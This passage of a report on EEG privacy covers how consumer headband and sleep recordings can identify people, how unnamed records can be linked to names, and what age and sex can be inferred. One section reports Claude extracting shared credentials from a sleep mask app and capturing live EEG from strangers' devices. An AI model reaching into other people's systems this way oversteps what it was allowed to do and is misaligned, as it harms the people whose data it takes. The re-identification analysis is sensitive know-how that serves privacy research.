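| 4 (Muse 2) | 18.2% | 13.1% | 6.4% |

Removing 89 of the 93 electrodes raised the one-second error only modestly, from 10.3 to 18.2 percent, probably because neighboring electrodes record much the same activity. Electrode location mattered even less. The error was 15.7 percent with twelve electrodes at the front of the head and 15.1 percent with twelve at the back, although alpha waves are usually strongest at the back. A headband's position on the forehead therefore doesn't put it at a great disadvantage.

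Recognition is less accurate with a single electrode, such as the one forehead sensor on NeuroSky's headsets. When Fallahi and colleagues tested NeuroShield on one laboratory channel at a time, without fine-tuning, its error averaged about 33 percent.

Recognition from one electrode can be more accurate if the wearer responds to a prompt, which a sleep headband doesn't provide. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, included in the review by Chan and colleagues, people read acronyms while a single electrode recorded the brain's response. According to the list in *In-ear EEG biometrics*, the program recognized 93 percent of recordings from nine people after 134 to 188 days.

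### Loose sensors and new models

The simulated Muse had the electrode positions of a real headband but the signal quality of a laboratory cap. At home, Maria Lund puts on her own headband, which has dry sensors, and no technician checks them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that dry electrodes can perform as well as wet ones, but caution that a method designed for one kind doesn't necessarily work with the other.

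Losing contact is more serious on a headband because it has so few sensors. If one of a Muse's four sensors lifts off the skin, a quarter of the channels are lost. Fallahi and colleagues removed channels at random from the new recordings but kept the reference recordings complete. NeuroShield's error barely changed until about 10 percent of the channels were missing, and after that it rose faster for headsets with fewer channels.

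A band that slips changes what each sensor picks up, which makes the recording less like the reference. The NeuroShield tests included an extreme version of this, comparing a reference from one region of the head with a new recording from another. Matching became less reliable, particularly with the Emotiv. Linking recordings from a customer's earbuds and forehead band would probably be harder than linking two nights of recordings from one device.

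Changing to a different headset model can reduce accuracy more than either problem. The 345-person collection contains recordings from three laboratory systems, so Fallahi and colleagues could use one system for the reference recording and another for the later session. The error was about 12.5 percent between two closely related systems, but 39 to 44 percent, not far from guessing, between one of these and a system from another manufacturer.

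The training data seems to explain part of the difference. In the first case, 122 people in the training group had used both systems, so the program could learn what stays the same when the equipment changes. In the second case, only a handful had. A headband maker whose customers upgrade from one model to the next would have recordings of many people on both models. A firmware update that changes how the device filters its signal could cause a similar but smaller shift, though these experiments did not test one.

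Recognition also becomes less accurate as people change. In the same collection, the error rose from 6.7 percent for sessions a day apart to 14.3 percent for those a year apart.

### Sleep from night to night

Sleep recordings are easier to compare than waking ones because a sleeper moves little, does no task and passes through the same stages every night. According to *The Relationship between Brain Morphology and Polysomnography in Healthy Good Sleepers*, De Gennaro and colleagues called the stable pattern of a person's sleep EEG a "fingerprint".

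Cox, Schapiro and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Differences in Frequency and Topography of Slow and Fast Sleep Spindles*, tested recognition on 28 healthy people who slept in a laboratory for two consecutive nights. They averaged each sleeper's power spectrum over 58 channels and many 30-second windows of non-REM sleep, then matched each spectrum from one night to the most similar spectrum from the other. About 90 percent of the matches were correct, compared with 3.6 percent expected from guessing.

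Sleep spindles, short bursts of faster waves in non-REM sleep, help distinguish one person's EEG from another's. Slow spindles are strongest toward the front of the head, and fast ones at the top and back. In Cox and colleagues' group, one person's fast spindles ran at 12.5 cycles a second and another's at 15.4, and the average was 13.5. Each person's frequency hardly changed between nights, with a correlation of 0.93 or more. Even a single electrode gave correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 for both kinds, though some people had no detectable slow-spindle peak at the front of the head.

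A stable feature can still be a poor identifier by itself. If spindle frequencies follow a bell curve and have a correlation r between nights, then knowing one night's value shrinks the plausible range for another night to

√(1 − r²)

of its original width. For r = 0.93 this is 37 percent. Maria's spindle frequency would narrow half a million customers to something like 180,000. The whole spectrum does much better because it combines many such features.

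In Cox and colleagues' recordings, the slowest waves in deep sleep peaked at nearly the same frequency in everyone, so this frequency doesn't help to tell people apart. How much deep sleep a person gets is more individual. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* followed 12 people through two laboratory visits at least two and a half months apart. The shares of the night they spent in light, intermediate and slow-wave sleep were stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.63 to 0.87. Their total sleep time did not differ reliably from person to person, perhaps because everyone had the same eight hours in bed.

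However, a program has to compare recordings from the same stage of sleep. Cox and colleagues found that one person's spectra from intermediate and deep sleep generally differed as much as the spectra of two different people. This is a small problem for a sleep headband, because its software already sorts the night into stages.

A larger and more recent study supports the same conclusion. Kyllönen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-like individual signatures dominate sleep EEG over insomnia-specific features*, recorded 198 people in Finland and the Netherlands for two consecutive laboratory nights each, and analyzed 20 channels. They used a method that places similar 30-second windows close together on a map without using the sleepers' identities. The windows clustered by person, and each person's two nights mostly fell in the same cluster. A simpler, linear method did not produce these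 clusters.

Kyllönen and colleagues also trained a program to sort windows into three levels of insomnia. It was about 98 percent accurate when it had trained on other windows from the same sleepers and nights. Accuracy fell to between 57 and 66 percent on a new night from the same sleepers, and to about a third, the same as guessing, for new sleepers. These figures are for classifying insomnia, not identifying people, but the pattern makes sense only if the program was recognizing individual sleepers and reusing the label it had learned for each. The drop on a new night also shows that testing on the same session used for training inflates accuracy for sleep recordings too.

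All of these sleepers wore many electrodes in a laboratory. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) used recordings closer to a headband's, with two channels recorded at home. At the starting point of its anonymization experiment, a program identified 35 people from these recordings with 86 percent accuracy, though noise from each person's equipment or bedroom may have helped.

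### What twins share

Genes influence sleep EEG as they do waking EEG. *Genetics of rapid eye movement sleep in humans* compared 32 identical with 14 fraternal twins and found a substantial genetic influence on the power spectrum of REM sleep. *Characterizing sleep spindles in 11,630 individuals from the National Sleep Research Resource* estimated from DNA data that genes explain about 45 percent of the variation in how often spindles occur. Siblings in that study also resembled each other, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

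A program could therefore confuse Maria with an identical twin more easily than with a stranger, but it would still have some information to tell the twins apart. When the researchers in the REM study ignored everything above 20 cycles a second, they became worse at grouping a person's consecutive nights but no worse at grouping twins. The faster waves seem to contain features that twins don't share. Kyllönen and colleagues likewise found that the fastest waves contributed most to their program's decisions.

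Muscle tension can also contaminate fast EEG activity. Kyllönen and colleagues checked for this and concluded that muscles were probably not the source of their result. A forehead band lies directly over a muscle, so the same features might be noisier in its recordings.

### Why a whole night is worth less than it seems

An eight-hour night contains 28,800 seconds of signal. If errors were independent across windows, even a weak program would be almost perfect after combining the windows from one minute of signal.

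Neighboring windows are not independent, though. In *Capturing individual variation in children's electroencephalograms during nREM sleep*, Heikkinen, Merz and colleagues (2026) tried to match one minute of intermediate sleep to another minute from the same child, using one recording from each of 782 children. They succeeded for 80 percent of the children when the two minutes were adjacent, but for only 36 percent when the minutes were further apart in the same ten-minute stretch. Much of the resemblance between adjacent minutes comes from the child's temporary state at the time.

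This shared state limits what pooling can achieve. Suppose the errors of any two windows from a session have a correlation ρ (rho). Averaging n windows then reduces the variance of the error to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times that of a single window. If ρ is 0, the variance keeps shrinking as n grows. If ρ is 0.5, it can never fall below half its original value, no matter how long the recording is.

Fallahi and colleagues measured how this works out in practice, using all 93 electrodes and later sessions of the same 100 people.

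| Seconds pooled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 10.3% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few seconds. These figures closely match what we would expect if errors were normally distributed and had a correlation of about 0.55 from one second to another. If so, 32 seconds provide less information than two independent seconds, and the error would level off at around 4.4 percent however long the session lasted. If the errors were independent, four seconds would reduce it to 0.6 percent.

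Fallahi and colleagues found the cause when they plotted the embeddings. Windows from one session sat close together, so most of them were near the person's reference or most were far from it, and using more seconds from the same session repeats the error. The cap may have shifted that day, or the wearer may have been tired or stressed.

Recognition from a real night's recording should be somewhat more accurate than this calculation suggests. The night includes several stages of sleep, and windows recorded hours apart are less affected by the same temporary state than adjacent ones. A hundred windows spread across the night would therefore help a program more than a hundred in a row. But if Maria's headband sits a centimeter too high at bedtime, it may well stay there until morning and affect every window.

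### Many nights, pulse and movement

A second night of recording helps more than extra hours of the first because it has different errors. In the simulation of the Muse's four electrodes, a second reference session cut the error from 9.1 to 6.4 percent when the program had four seconds of the following session. With all 93 electrodes, the error fell from 3.0 to 1.5 percent. Third and later reference sessions brought no steady improvement.

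Those later sessions might have helped more if the researchers had also pooled several unidentified sessions from the same person. Each test used a single new session, so poor sensor readings that day could still prevent a match. A company that keeps all of a customer's nightly recordings under one code has dozens or hundreds of unidentified sessions to pool. Averaging them would cancel out the effects of a particular evening, but not a lasting change such as aging or a new headset.

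A large archive also makes it possible to train a better program. Fallahi and colleagues found that the error fell steadily as they added people to the training group, and estimated that 2,000 to 16,000 people might bring it close to the standards for commercial biometrics. NeuroShield later tested this in part by training on nearly 16,000 people and then fine-tuning, which lowered the one-second error on the same laboratory collection only from 10.3 to 7.7 percent.

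One reason may be that most of those people were hospital patients who averaged fewer than two recordings each. In the NeuroShield experiments, adding people with a single session to the training data did not reliably help once the model had been trained on everyone with several sessions. Customers who wear a headband every night provide the repeated sessions needed to train such a model.

Headbands also record pulse and movement, which could help to separate people whose brainwaves look alike. Measurements of Maria's resting pulse and how often she turns over don't depend on how well the electrodes touch her forehead, so their errors would be partly independent of those in the EEG, although a fever or a late drink could alter all three. None of the experiments above combined these signals, so how much they would improve recognition is unknown.

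### Half a million customers

No published study appears to have measured identification across a company's whole user base. The real Emotiv recordings cover 30 people, the simulated Muse test covers 100, and the hospital test covers 920 patients, while Muse advertises more than 500,000 members. In 2018 Chan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated how distinctive EEG is in a large population.

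As a rough estimate, a search for Maria among 500,000 customers would accept about 32,000 strangers at the threshold where the simulated Muse has its best error rate, 6.4 percent. With a stricter threshold, all 93 electrodes and four seconds of signal, Fallahi and colleagues could limit false matches to one in 10,000, or about 50 strangers among 500,000. At that setting, the program rejected the right person 65 percent of the time.

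Longer recordings look much more promising. With sixteen four-second windows from each session, Fallahi and colleagues report that NeuroShield rejected the right Emotiv wearer 12.7 percent of the time at the same rate of false matches. But the test used only some of the 870 possible pairings of one person's reference with another person's recording among 30 people. That is too few to establish a false-match rate of one in 10,000 for the general public, because one pair of people with similar brainwaves could change that rate considerably.

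It is also unknown how well recognition works when thousands of people wear dry sleep bands such as the Muse S or the Dreem at home for months. The companies are best placed to find out. They could use each customer's early nights as references, try to match the later nights to them, and measure how accuracy changes as the pool grows from a hundred people to the entire user base.

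## How could a name be put to an unnamed recording?

Recognizing Maria Lund's brainwaves, even perfectly, doesn't reveal her name. The headband maker has her name in her account, so it could easily identify her, as could a firm that buys the company. An outsider would have to work from details stored with the recording, such as her age and the time she fell asleep, or match the signal to another recording labeled with her name. That is much harder, and nobody appears to have published a case of identifying a customer from anonymized consumer EEG.

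### Rejoining a recording to its account

An employee, a thief or anyone else who has both the pseudonymized recordings and the table that links codes to customers can look Maria up in seconds. A firm that buys the whole company would normally get both too, and most of the companies that *Science* reviewed allow brain data to pass to a buyer. A research partner who receives only the coded recordings can't look anyone up.

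Some systems don't need a table. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, describe one for hospitals that want to notice when two of them have treated the same patient. Each hospital puts the patient's ID and a shared secret key into a standard formula:

code = HMAC(secret key, patient ID).

The formula is impractical to reverse, but it always gives the same code for the same patient and key. A headband maker could use it with email addresses. Anyone with the secret key and a customer list could then recompute every customer's code and find Maria's, even if the company had never stored a table matching customers to codes. Sadiq and Toorani keep the code out of the data they would release to researchers, because a stable code could let someone link a patient's records even after the hospital has added noise.

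Deleting the key doesn't help much if the company still has the original recording in Maria's account. A copy made for AI training contains the same voltages, so a computer can search the accounts for the same sequence of numbers, as it would search for a duplicate file. This works even if brainwaves are not distinctive at all, and a few seconds of signal should be enough.

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled against EMOTIV and ordered it to delete the data of Senator Guido Girardi, who had used its Insight headset. The court assumed that EMOTIV could tell which data were his, since it could not delete them otherwise. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* describes the ruling as the world's first on commercial neurodata.

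A cautious company could give each night's recording a new code, so that nobody could collect all of Maria's nights under one label. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (2024) tested this kind of protection on household electricity readings. The researchers' program matched users from one week to the next by their electricity consumption, although their codes had changed. They tried it on pools of 2 to 67,309 users, most of whom were not in the training data. Accuracy fell as the pool grew, but changing the codes frequently did not stop the attack. Electricity use is a very different signal from EEG, but in both cases new codes help only if nobody can match the underlying signals.

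### Age, bedtime and other details

Someone without the key can start with the other information in the file. Suppose half a million unnamed records include the personal details that EMOTIV collects. If half the customers are women, knowing Maria's sex leaves 250,000 candidates. If one in 50 of them is 43 years old, 5,000 remain. If 2 percent of those live in her country, 100 remain, and if a tenth of those are left-handed, 10 remain. Her education or the number of languages she speaks could then single her out. These shares are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the details are unrelated.

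Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic details would be enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset, a result that *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites as a reason to doubt claims of anonymity. The figure reflects how rarely two people share all 15 details, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider would know them. To name Maria's record, an outsider must either know her personally or have another source that lists the same details beside her name.

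Pernet and colleagues describe a background attack, in which a neighbor who knows that a woman took part in a study might find her in the participant list by her age and occupation. In a linkage attack, a stranger compares the ages and postal codes in a dataset with a public list such as a voter register. They also describe a homogeneity attack, which doesn't require finding the person's record. If a company released recordings from an insomnia program, anyone who knew that Maria had joined it would learn that she sleeps badly.

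In *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, Kibsgaard and colleagues examined the participant information that researchers share with brain scans. Scores from questionnaires and clinical scales carried a low risk of identification. Demographic details carried a higher risk because many participants were likely to have a unique combination of them. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the details less specific. For example, changing a woman's listed age from "43" to "40 to 49" would mean that roughly ten times as many women fit the description. Deleting age and sex doesn't fully hide them, because a program can estimate both from the EEG.

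A sleep headband's time stamps may be more revealing than the demographics. Suppose customers' bedtimes are spread evenly over three hours, and someone knows Maria's to the nearest ten minutes. One customer in 18 would fit on any one night. If bedtimes varied independently from night to night, only one in 1.9 million would fit on all of five nights, so five nights would usually be enough to pick her out of half a million customers. Most people keep fairly regular hours, so it would take more nights than that, but a company's archive can contain hundreds per customer.

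The time stamps in the leaked EEG file can help someone identify Maria only if they know from another source when she sleeps or meditates. Her partner knows roughly when she goes to bed, and the maker of her fitness watch may know to the minute. If she posts her meditation sessions online, anyone can see when they took place.

### Matching the signal to a named recording

Brainwaves can help identify Maria even when the file has no code, age or time stamp, but only if someone has a reference recording of her. Few people have ever had an EEG, but those who have may have left one in any of several places.

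| Where the reference is | Does it carry a name? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic | Yes, in the clinic's own files | Restricted access and different equipment |
| An employer | Yes | Few employers record EEG |
| A public research dataset | Usually not | A match leads to another unnamed record |
| A second account with the same company | Yes | Normally only the company can compare them |

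An employer that monitors its workers with EEG headbands knows who wore each one and could accumulate hundreds of hours of recordings per worker. Scientific American reports that train conductors on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors throughout the working day. According to Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*, the headbands are reportedly mandatory, and workers who seem inattentive can face discipline or dismissal.

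A match with a public research dataset can still help someone trying to identify Maria. If the research record contains her occupation and postal code and the headband record doesn't, linking the two gives that person new details to look up elsewhere.

Matching is easiest when someone opens a second account with the same company, because both sets of recordings may come from the same model of headset. EMOTIV, for example, may keep recordings from deleted accounts. If Maria deleted her account and later opened a new one, the company could compare the old recordings with her new ones and link the old ones to her again. Nothing suggests that EMOTIV does this.

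Companies that train brain foundation models may also have two recordings of one person from different sources. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers combine public clinical and research datasets with recordings from commercial devices. The public recordings generally have no names, but a headband maker has its customers' names. It could therefore identify someone in a hospital dataset by matching their recording to one from a customer's account.

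Matching is much less reliable across different equipment. In Fallahi and colleagues' tests, accuracy between two manufacturers' systems was close to chance. No published experiment seems to have matched people's hospital EEGs to recordings from their own headbands.

Someone who wants to name everyone in a leaked archive needs a named reference recording of each person. A jealous partner or an employer in a lawsuit would only want to know whether one particular person is in the archive, so they would need just one recording of that person.

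### The 2026 expert consensus

Many brain researchers consider EEG fairly safe to share. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that even if someone broke into an EEG database, it would be difficult to identify people from their brainwaves, whereas identifying someone from a face or a voice is easy. *FAIR human neuroscientific data sharing to advance AI driven research and applications* similarly compares EEG with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scan of the head can include the face, which software can compare with photographs on social media, but EEG contains no such anatomical detail.

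In November 2026 Pernet and colleagues published the most systematic version of this view, based on several rounds of expert ratings. In the first round, 22 experts each listed the kinds of brain data that researchers share and rated them from 1 (fully anonymous) to 5 (the person would be easy to identify, for instance through public sources). A 3 meant the data had unique features, but extracting them took expertise or linking them to a person seemed unlikely.

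Some experts had interpreted the question as how likely it was that anyone could find a name, and others as how distinctive the data were. The organizers therefore asked for two separate ratings in the second round, which covered 34 types of data. They also supplied published evidence for and against each risk. Smaller groups then met online to discuss the results. These are the final ratings for EEG, which also apply to MEG, with head scans for comparison.

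| Type of data | Re-identification | Singling out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or preprocessed signals | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Power spectrum | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Average response to a stimulus | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Connectivity between channels | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Raw MRI or CT scan of the head | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Pernet and colleagues classified all the EEG types as "distinctive" and only the raw head scans as "identifiable". Their main reason is that few databases link brain recordings to names, so an outsider has almost nothing to compare an unnamed recording with. Hospitals do have such databases, but they control and monitor access to them.

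They also criticize the many papers in their field that use the terms "identification" or "fingerprinting" when they have shown only that brain data are unique to each person. Lawyers and data protection officers may then conclude that the data reveal who someone is. The criticism applies to much of the research on EEG recognition, which relies on closed-set tests.

The EEG ratings are less reliable. The power spectrum has higher ratings than the raw signal, but anyone can calculate it from the raw signal, so the raw signal must be at least as revealing. A company that holds raw recordings should therefore be judged by the power spectrum's two ratings. Pernet and colleagues estimate that between 38 and 67 percent of the data types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The higher figure makes little sense because it includes raw EEG but excludes the power spectrum.

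Only four of the eight experts invited to the discussion group that covered EEG took part, and they changed none of the EEG ratings. The invitation said that the paper would help brain researchers discuss data sharing with lawyers, so many participants probably had an interest in keeping sharing easy. Even so, their claim about missing databases seems to be true for outsiders at present.

### How the number of candidates changes the odds

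Suppose someone has Maria's hospital EEG and a leaked archive of unnamed recordings from a million headband customers, including her. Their matching program recognizes the right person 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches her to 0.1 percent of other people. It will probably find Maria, but it will also match about 1,000 strangers, and the searcher can't tell which recording is hers.

Now suppose the recordings come with age, sex and country. If half the customers are women, one in 50 of those is Maria's age, and one in 20 of the rest lives in her country, 500 candidates remain. The program would wrongly accept 0.5 of them on average. With h for the rate of correct acceptance, f for the rate of false acceptance and N for the number of candidates, the share of matches that are right is

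h / (h + f(N − 1)).

For 500 candidates this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.499), or about 64 percent.

| Candidates | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

The program is equally good in every row. Adding three ordinary personal details turned a useless search into one that is right more than half the time, so a company that leaves such details in its files also makes the brainwave recordings easier to link to a name.

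The 64 percent is an average over all matches. If the program returns exactly one match among the 500, that match is right about 95 percent of the time, assuming Maria is in the archive. If there is only an even chance that she bought the headband, a single match is right about 62 percent of the time, and the rest of the time the searcher attributes a stranger's sleep problems to her.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes the same problem for systems that screen whole populations. It defines a critical population size, at which a search should produce about one false alert. For our program, that is 1,000 people. In the paper's model, the critical size grows exponentially with the number of attributes the system checks. For example, if Maria's pulse provided a second, independent test as accurate as the EEG, requiring both to match would raise the critical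 size from 1,000 to one million. But the program would miss her more often, because she would have to match on both tests.

The accuracy in this example is higher than the simulated four-electrode Muse achieved. At the Muse's best equal error rate, 6.4 percent, only about 3 percent of matches among 500 candidates would be right. With about 16 candidates, a match would be as likely to be right as wrong. With NeuroShield's results for the 14-electrode Emotiv headset, about 95 percent of matches among 500 candidates would be right, but those results come from only 30 people.

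Researchers have measured how matching accuracy falls in very large groups for MRI scans, but not for EEG. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated matching head scans to photographs after software had removed the face from the scans. Pernet and colleagues report that the right person came first 9.6 percent of the time among 157 candidates, 0.8 percent among 6,500 and 0.03 percent among 865,000. Accuracy thus fell to about a fifth of its previous level with each tenfold increase in candidates.

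These numbers are reassuring about mass re-identification, but the scans still carry identifying information in a large group. Accuracy was about 15 times chance with 157 candidates and 260 times chance with 865,000. A match too weak to name anyone by itself can still help someone with other clues.

The MRI figures also can't be applied directly to EEG. In the hospital EEG test, the program chose correctly 47 percent of the time among 920 patients, far better than 9.6 percent among 157. If accuracy fell from there as steeply as it did for the scans, it would be about 0.7 percent among 500,000 people, but EEG accuracy might fall more slowly or more quickly.

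### What companies hold that researchers don't

Pernet and colleagues asked their experts to assume that researchers had already removed names, addresses and other identifying information from the files. The ratings cover only the brain data and exclude people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain. Pernet and colleagues warn that demographic details need a separate assessment. A headband maker's situation is different because it has email addresses and payment records, and its files may include device numbers and exact times.

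A headband maker that stores EEG in its customers' accounts has a database of "brain-prints", although Pernet and colleagues write in their glossary that brain fingerprinting can't lead to identification because no such databases exist. Outsiders can't search the headband maker's database, but the company can, and so could a firm that bought the company or an intruder who copied its files.

Recordings in research datasets usually come from one or two visits, whereas a headband customer may record hundreds of nights. Pernet and colleagues recommend using the ratings as evidence about a particular situation and revising them as reference datasets become available.

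They also argue that sharing brain data is in theory no riskier than the behavioral profiling that digital companies do every day, using clicks, typing rhythms and device information to single people out for advertising. The comparison may reassure a university deciding whether to publish a dataset, but it is less reassuring for a headband customer, because companies already single people out this way without needing their names.

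### Documented leaks and exposures

Outsiders have obtained consumer EEG data at least once. In early 2026 an engineer bought a sleep mask on Kickstarter from a small Chinese company. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* identifies him as Aimilios Hatzistamou. The mask kept disconnecting from its app, so he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a control panel for it.

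In *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*, aimilios describes how Claude took apart the mask's phone app and found login details for the company's server, which were the same in every copy of the app. When Claude used them, the server began sending live data from about 25 devices, including other people's sleep masks, air quality monitors and sensors that detect whether someone is in a room. Claude captured a couple of minutes of EEG from two masks. One wearer seemed to be in REM sleep and the other in deep sleep. The same login would have let aimilios send electrical pulses to the muscles around a stranger's eyes.

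Hatzistamou didn't report finding any names, so this was a leak of unnamed EEG rather than a re-identification. He withheld the product's name and told the company about the problem. The work took Claude about half an hour with little human help, so obtaining such data no longer requires a specialist. Naming the people recorded would have required other data, such as a list of which customer bought which mask.

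Another reported leak involves BrainCo, whose FocusCalm headband scores users' concentration. The news outlet Hunterbrook Media published an investigation of the company in September 2025. According to one later headline, the brain data of "Leclerc" had leaked and military researchers might misuse it. According to Mindwise, the allegations were that BrainCo may have collected EEG from elite athletes and schoolchildren and stored it on servers abroad. Mindwise takes no position on whether the allegations are true. They concern who collected the data and where it went, and nobody claimed to have identified the person behind an unnamed recording.

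The lack of published cases is fairly good evidence that outsiders rarely identify people from consumer EEG recordings, though a thief would have little reason to publish. It is much weaker evidence that the companies rarely do so, because an employee who reconnected recordings to customer accounts would leave no public trace, and the customers would probably never find out.

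## Which health conditions and personal traits can EEG reveal?

A program can usually identify which stage of sleep Maria Lund was in from her headband's signal, and it can estimate her age with an average error of about eight years. Programs can also infer sex fairly well, at least from laboratory recordings. The strongest results on disease come from hospital equipment with sensors that headbands lack, and much of the accuracy of those results comes from knowing the patient's age. The evidence is weakest for depression, ADHD, personality and cognitive ability.

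### Sleep stage and age

Sleep stages are the easiest to read from a headband, because the slow waves of deep sleep are large and look much the same in everyone. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model built on hospital data works on recordings from simpler devices. The team trained SleepFM-2 on 235,865 nights from sleep laboratories, where sensors also record the heart, muscles and breathing, then left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on program for each new device.

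SleepFM-2 had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.65 on two collections of headband recordings and 0.75 on in-ear recordings, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 on hospital recordings. An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement with human experts, and the score falls when a program misses windows of a sleep stage or gives windows the wrong label. Other models do worse with so few electrodes. *BrainCodes* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.53 for its own model on a different set of in-ear recordings, and 0.42 for the best competitor. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories.

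Headbands lack a sensor for the heart's electrical signal (ECG), but sleep staging hardly depends on it. *Comparative Analysis of State-of-the-Art Foundation Models for Sleep Analysis Under Channel Reduction* (2026) compared six models, and four did better with EEG alone than with ECG added.

Age also has clear effects on EEG. The alpha peak slows over adult life, and the slow waves of deep sleep weaken. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* (Hashemi, Pino and colleagues, 2016) measured the waking changes in 6,029 Muse users aged 18 to 88 who had opted into a research program. The users closed their eyes and thought of examples of a category, then counted their breaths. The researchers discarded 47 percent of the sessions because of noise.

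At one electrode behind the ear, the alpha peak slowed by about 0.02 cycles a second per year of age, or over 40 years by about 0.7 cycles a second in men and 1.0 in women. But people of the same age differed far more than the average 30-year-old and the average 60-year-old did. Hashemi and colleagues fitted their curves to the average for each age, so the close fits they report describe groups. Someone could learn little about Maria's age from her alpha peak alone.

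A program can do better by combining many features. Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Interaxon, did this in *Do try this at home* with recordings from the company's database of "anonymized" Muse S users. They used one night's recording from each of 1,020 people and one meditation session from each of 4,191.

For each night, the researchers sorted the signal into sleep stages and split it into nine frequency bands. They then calculated the covariance of the four channels, both within and between the bands, and used the resulting 3,330 numbers in a linear formula to predict age. They repeated the test 100 times, each time holding back a tenth of the recordings for testing, and never included the same person in both the training and the test data.

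Age estimates from sleep recordings were off by an average of 7.6 years, compared with 11.4 years for always guessing the median age. Estimates from meditation recordings were off by an average of 9.3 years, compared with 12.1 for guessing the median. The most useful feature was the signal's strength at 12 to 15 cycles a second in intermediate sleep, where spindles occur. The second most useful was the strength of slow waves in deep sleep.

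These errors are close to those from hospital equipment. *Brain Age from the Electroencephalogram of Sleep* (Sun, Paixao and colleagues, 2018) reports an average error of 8.1 years for healthy people. SleepFM, the predecessor of SleepFM-2, had an error of 7.3 years with the full set of laboratory sensors (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026, *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*). The comparison is rough because the error depends on how widely the participants' ages vary, and Banville and colleagues used only recordings with excellent signal quality. Still, four dry electrodes seem to lose little of the information about age. *BrainYears* (Lore, Julihn and colleagues) reports an error of 4.4 years from Sens.ai, another consumer headset.

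A company with hundreds of nights from Maria could average its estimates, but the gain would be limited. In Banville and colleagues' sleep data, the gap between estimated and real age had a standard deviation of 9.9 years across people. For four users with many recordings, it varied by about 4.4 years from night to night. If those four are typical, averaging away all the nightly variation would leave

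√(9.9² − 4.4²) ≈ 8.9 years.

Most of the gap is therefore a lasting difference between people. Some people's EEG looks older or younger than they are, so researchers have asked whether this reflects their health.

### Sex

In Hashemi and colleagues' Muse recordings, women's brainwaves were stronger than men's in most frequency bands, with the largest difference in beta waves at the forehead. According to the fitted curves, at age 42, women's beta power there was about 1.6 to 1.8 times men's during meditation. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including differences in skull thickness and in the brain's outer layer. They compared averages and did not try to infer any individual's sex.

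SleepFM inferred individuals' sex with an AUROC of 0.86. This means that, for a randomly chosen man and woman, it had an 86% chance of giving the woman the higher score for being female, compared with 50% for guessing. SleepFM also used heart, muscle and breathing signals, so a program with only a headband's EEG might do worse.

In a University of Waterloo research paper, Moodi tested the brain foundation model LaBraM on EEG alone. The model inferred sex with up to 86.6 percent accuracy, and still reached about 85 percent when it was trained on recordings made during mental tasks and tested on a separate set made at rest. It identified the correct age group only 55 percent of the time. Sex may therefore be easier to infer than age from short waking recordings.

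### When a program recognizes the person instead of the trait

Researchers usually cut each person's recording into many short windows. If they divide the windows at random, some of Maria's end up in the training data and others in the test data. A program can then learn to recognize her signals and repeat the label attached to them in training, "43 years old". It gets a high score without learning anything about age, and would do just as well if the researchers gave every participant a random color as a label. It would be useless for a new customer whose label wasn't in the training data.

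This seems to be why Kyllönen and colleagues' insomnia program was almost perfect on familiar nights but no better than guessing on new sleepers.

The same problem may affect *NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026), which used laboratory EEG from 36 people, recorded before and during mental arithmetic. It reduced each window of EEG to 17 numbers, such as the power in each band and the difference between the left and right sides of the head. In two sets of experiments, it trained three standard programs to infer each person's sex, age group and identity, and reported the best balanced accuracy.

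| Inferred from the unprotected data | First experiments | Second experiments | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.500 |
| Age group (three groups) | 0.789 | 0.322 | 0.333 |
| Identity (36 people) | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.028 |

Age inference was strong in the first set of experiments and no better than guessing in the second, although both used the same people and the same 17 features. Gomasta and colleagues say only that the two sets used "different data partitions" and don't describe how they divided the data in either.

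We can at least calculate what recognition alone would achieve. Suppose a program recognizes the person in a share r of the windows and looks up the trait, and in the remaining windows it guesses with accuracy c. Its accuracy on the trait is then

r + (1 − r)c.

In the first experiments r was 0.692, which gives 0.795 for age and 0.846 for sex. The reported figures are 0.789 and 0.858, about what we would expect if the programs had only recognized people and learned nothing about age or sex. But a real signal could produce the same numbers.

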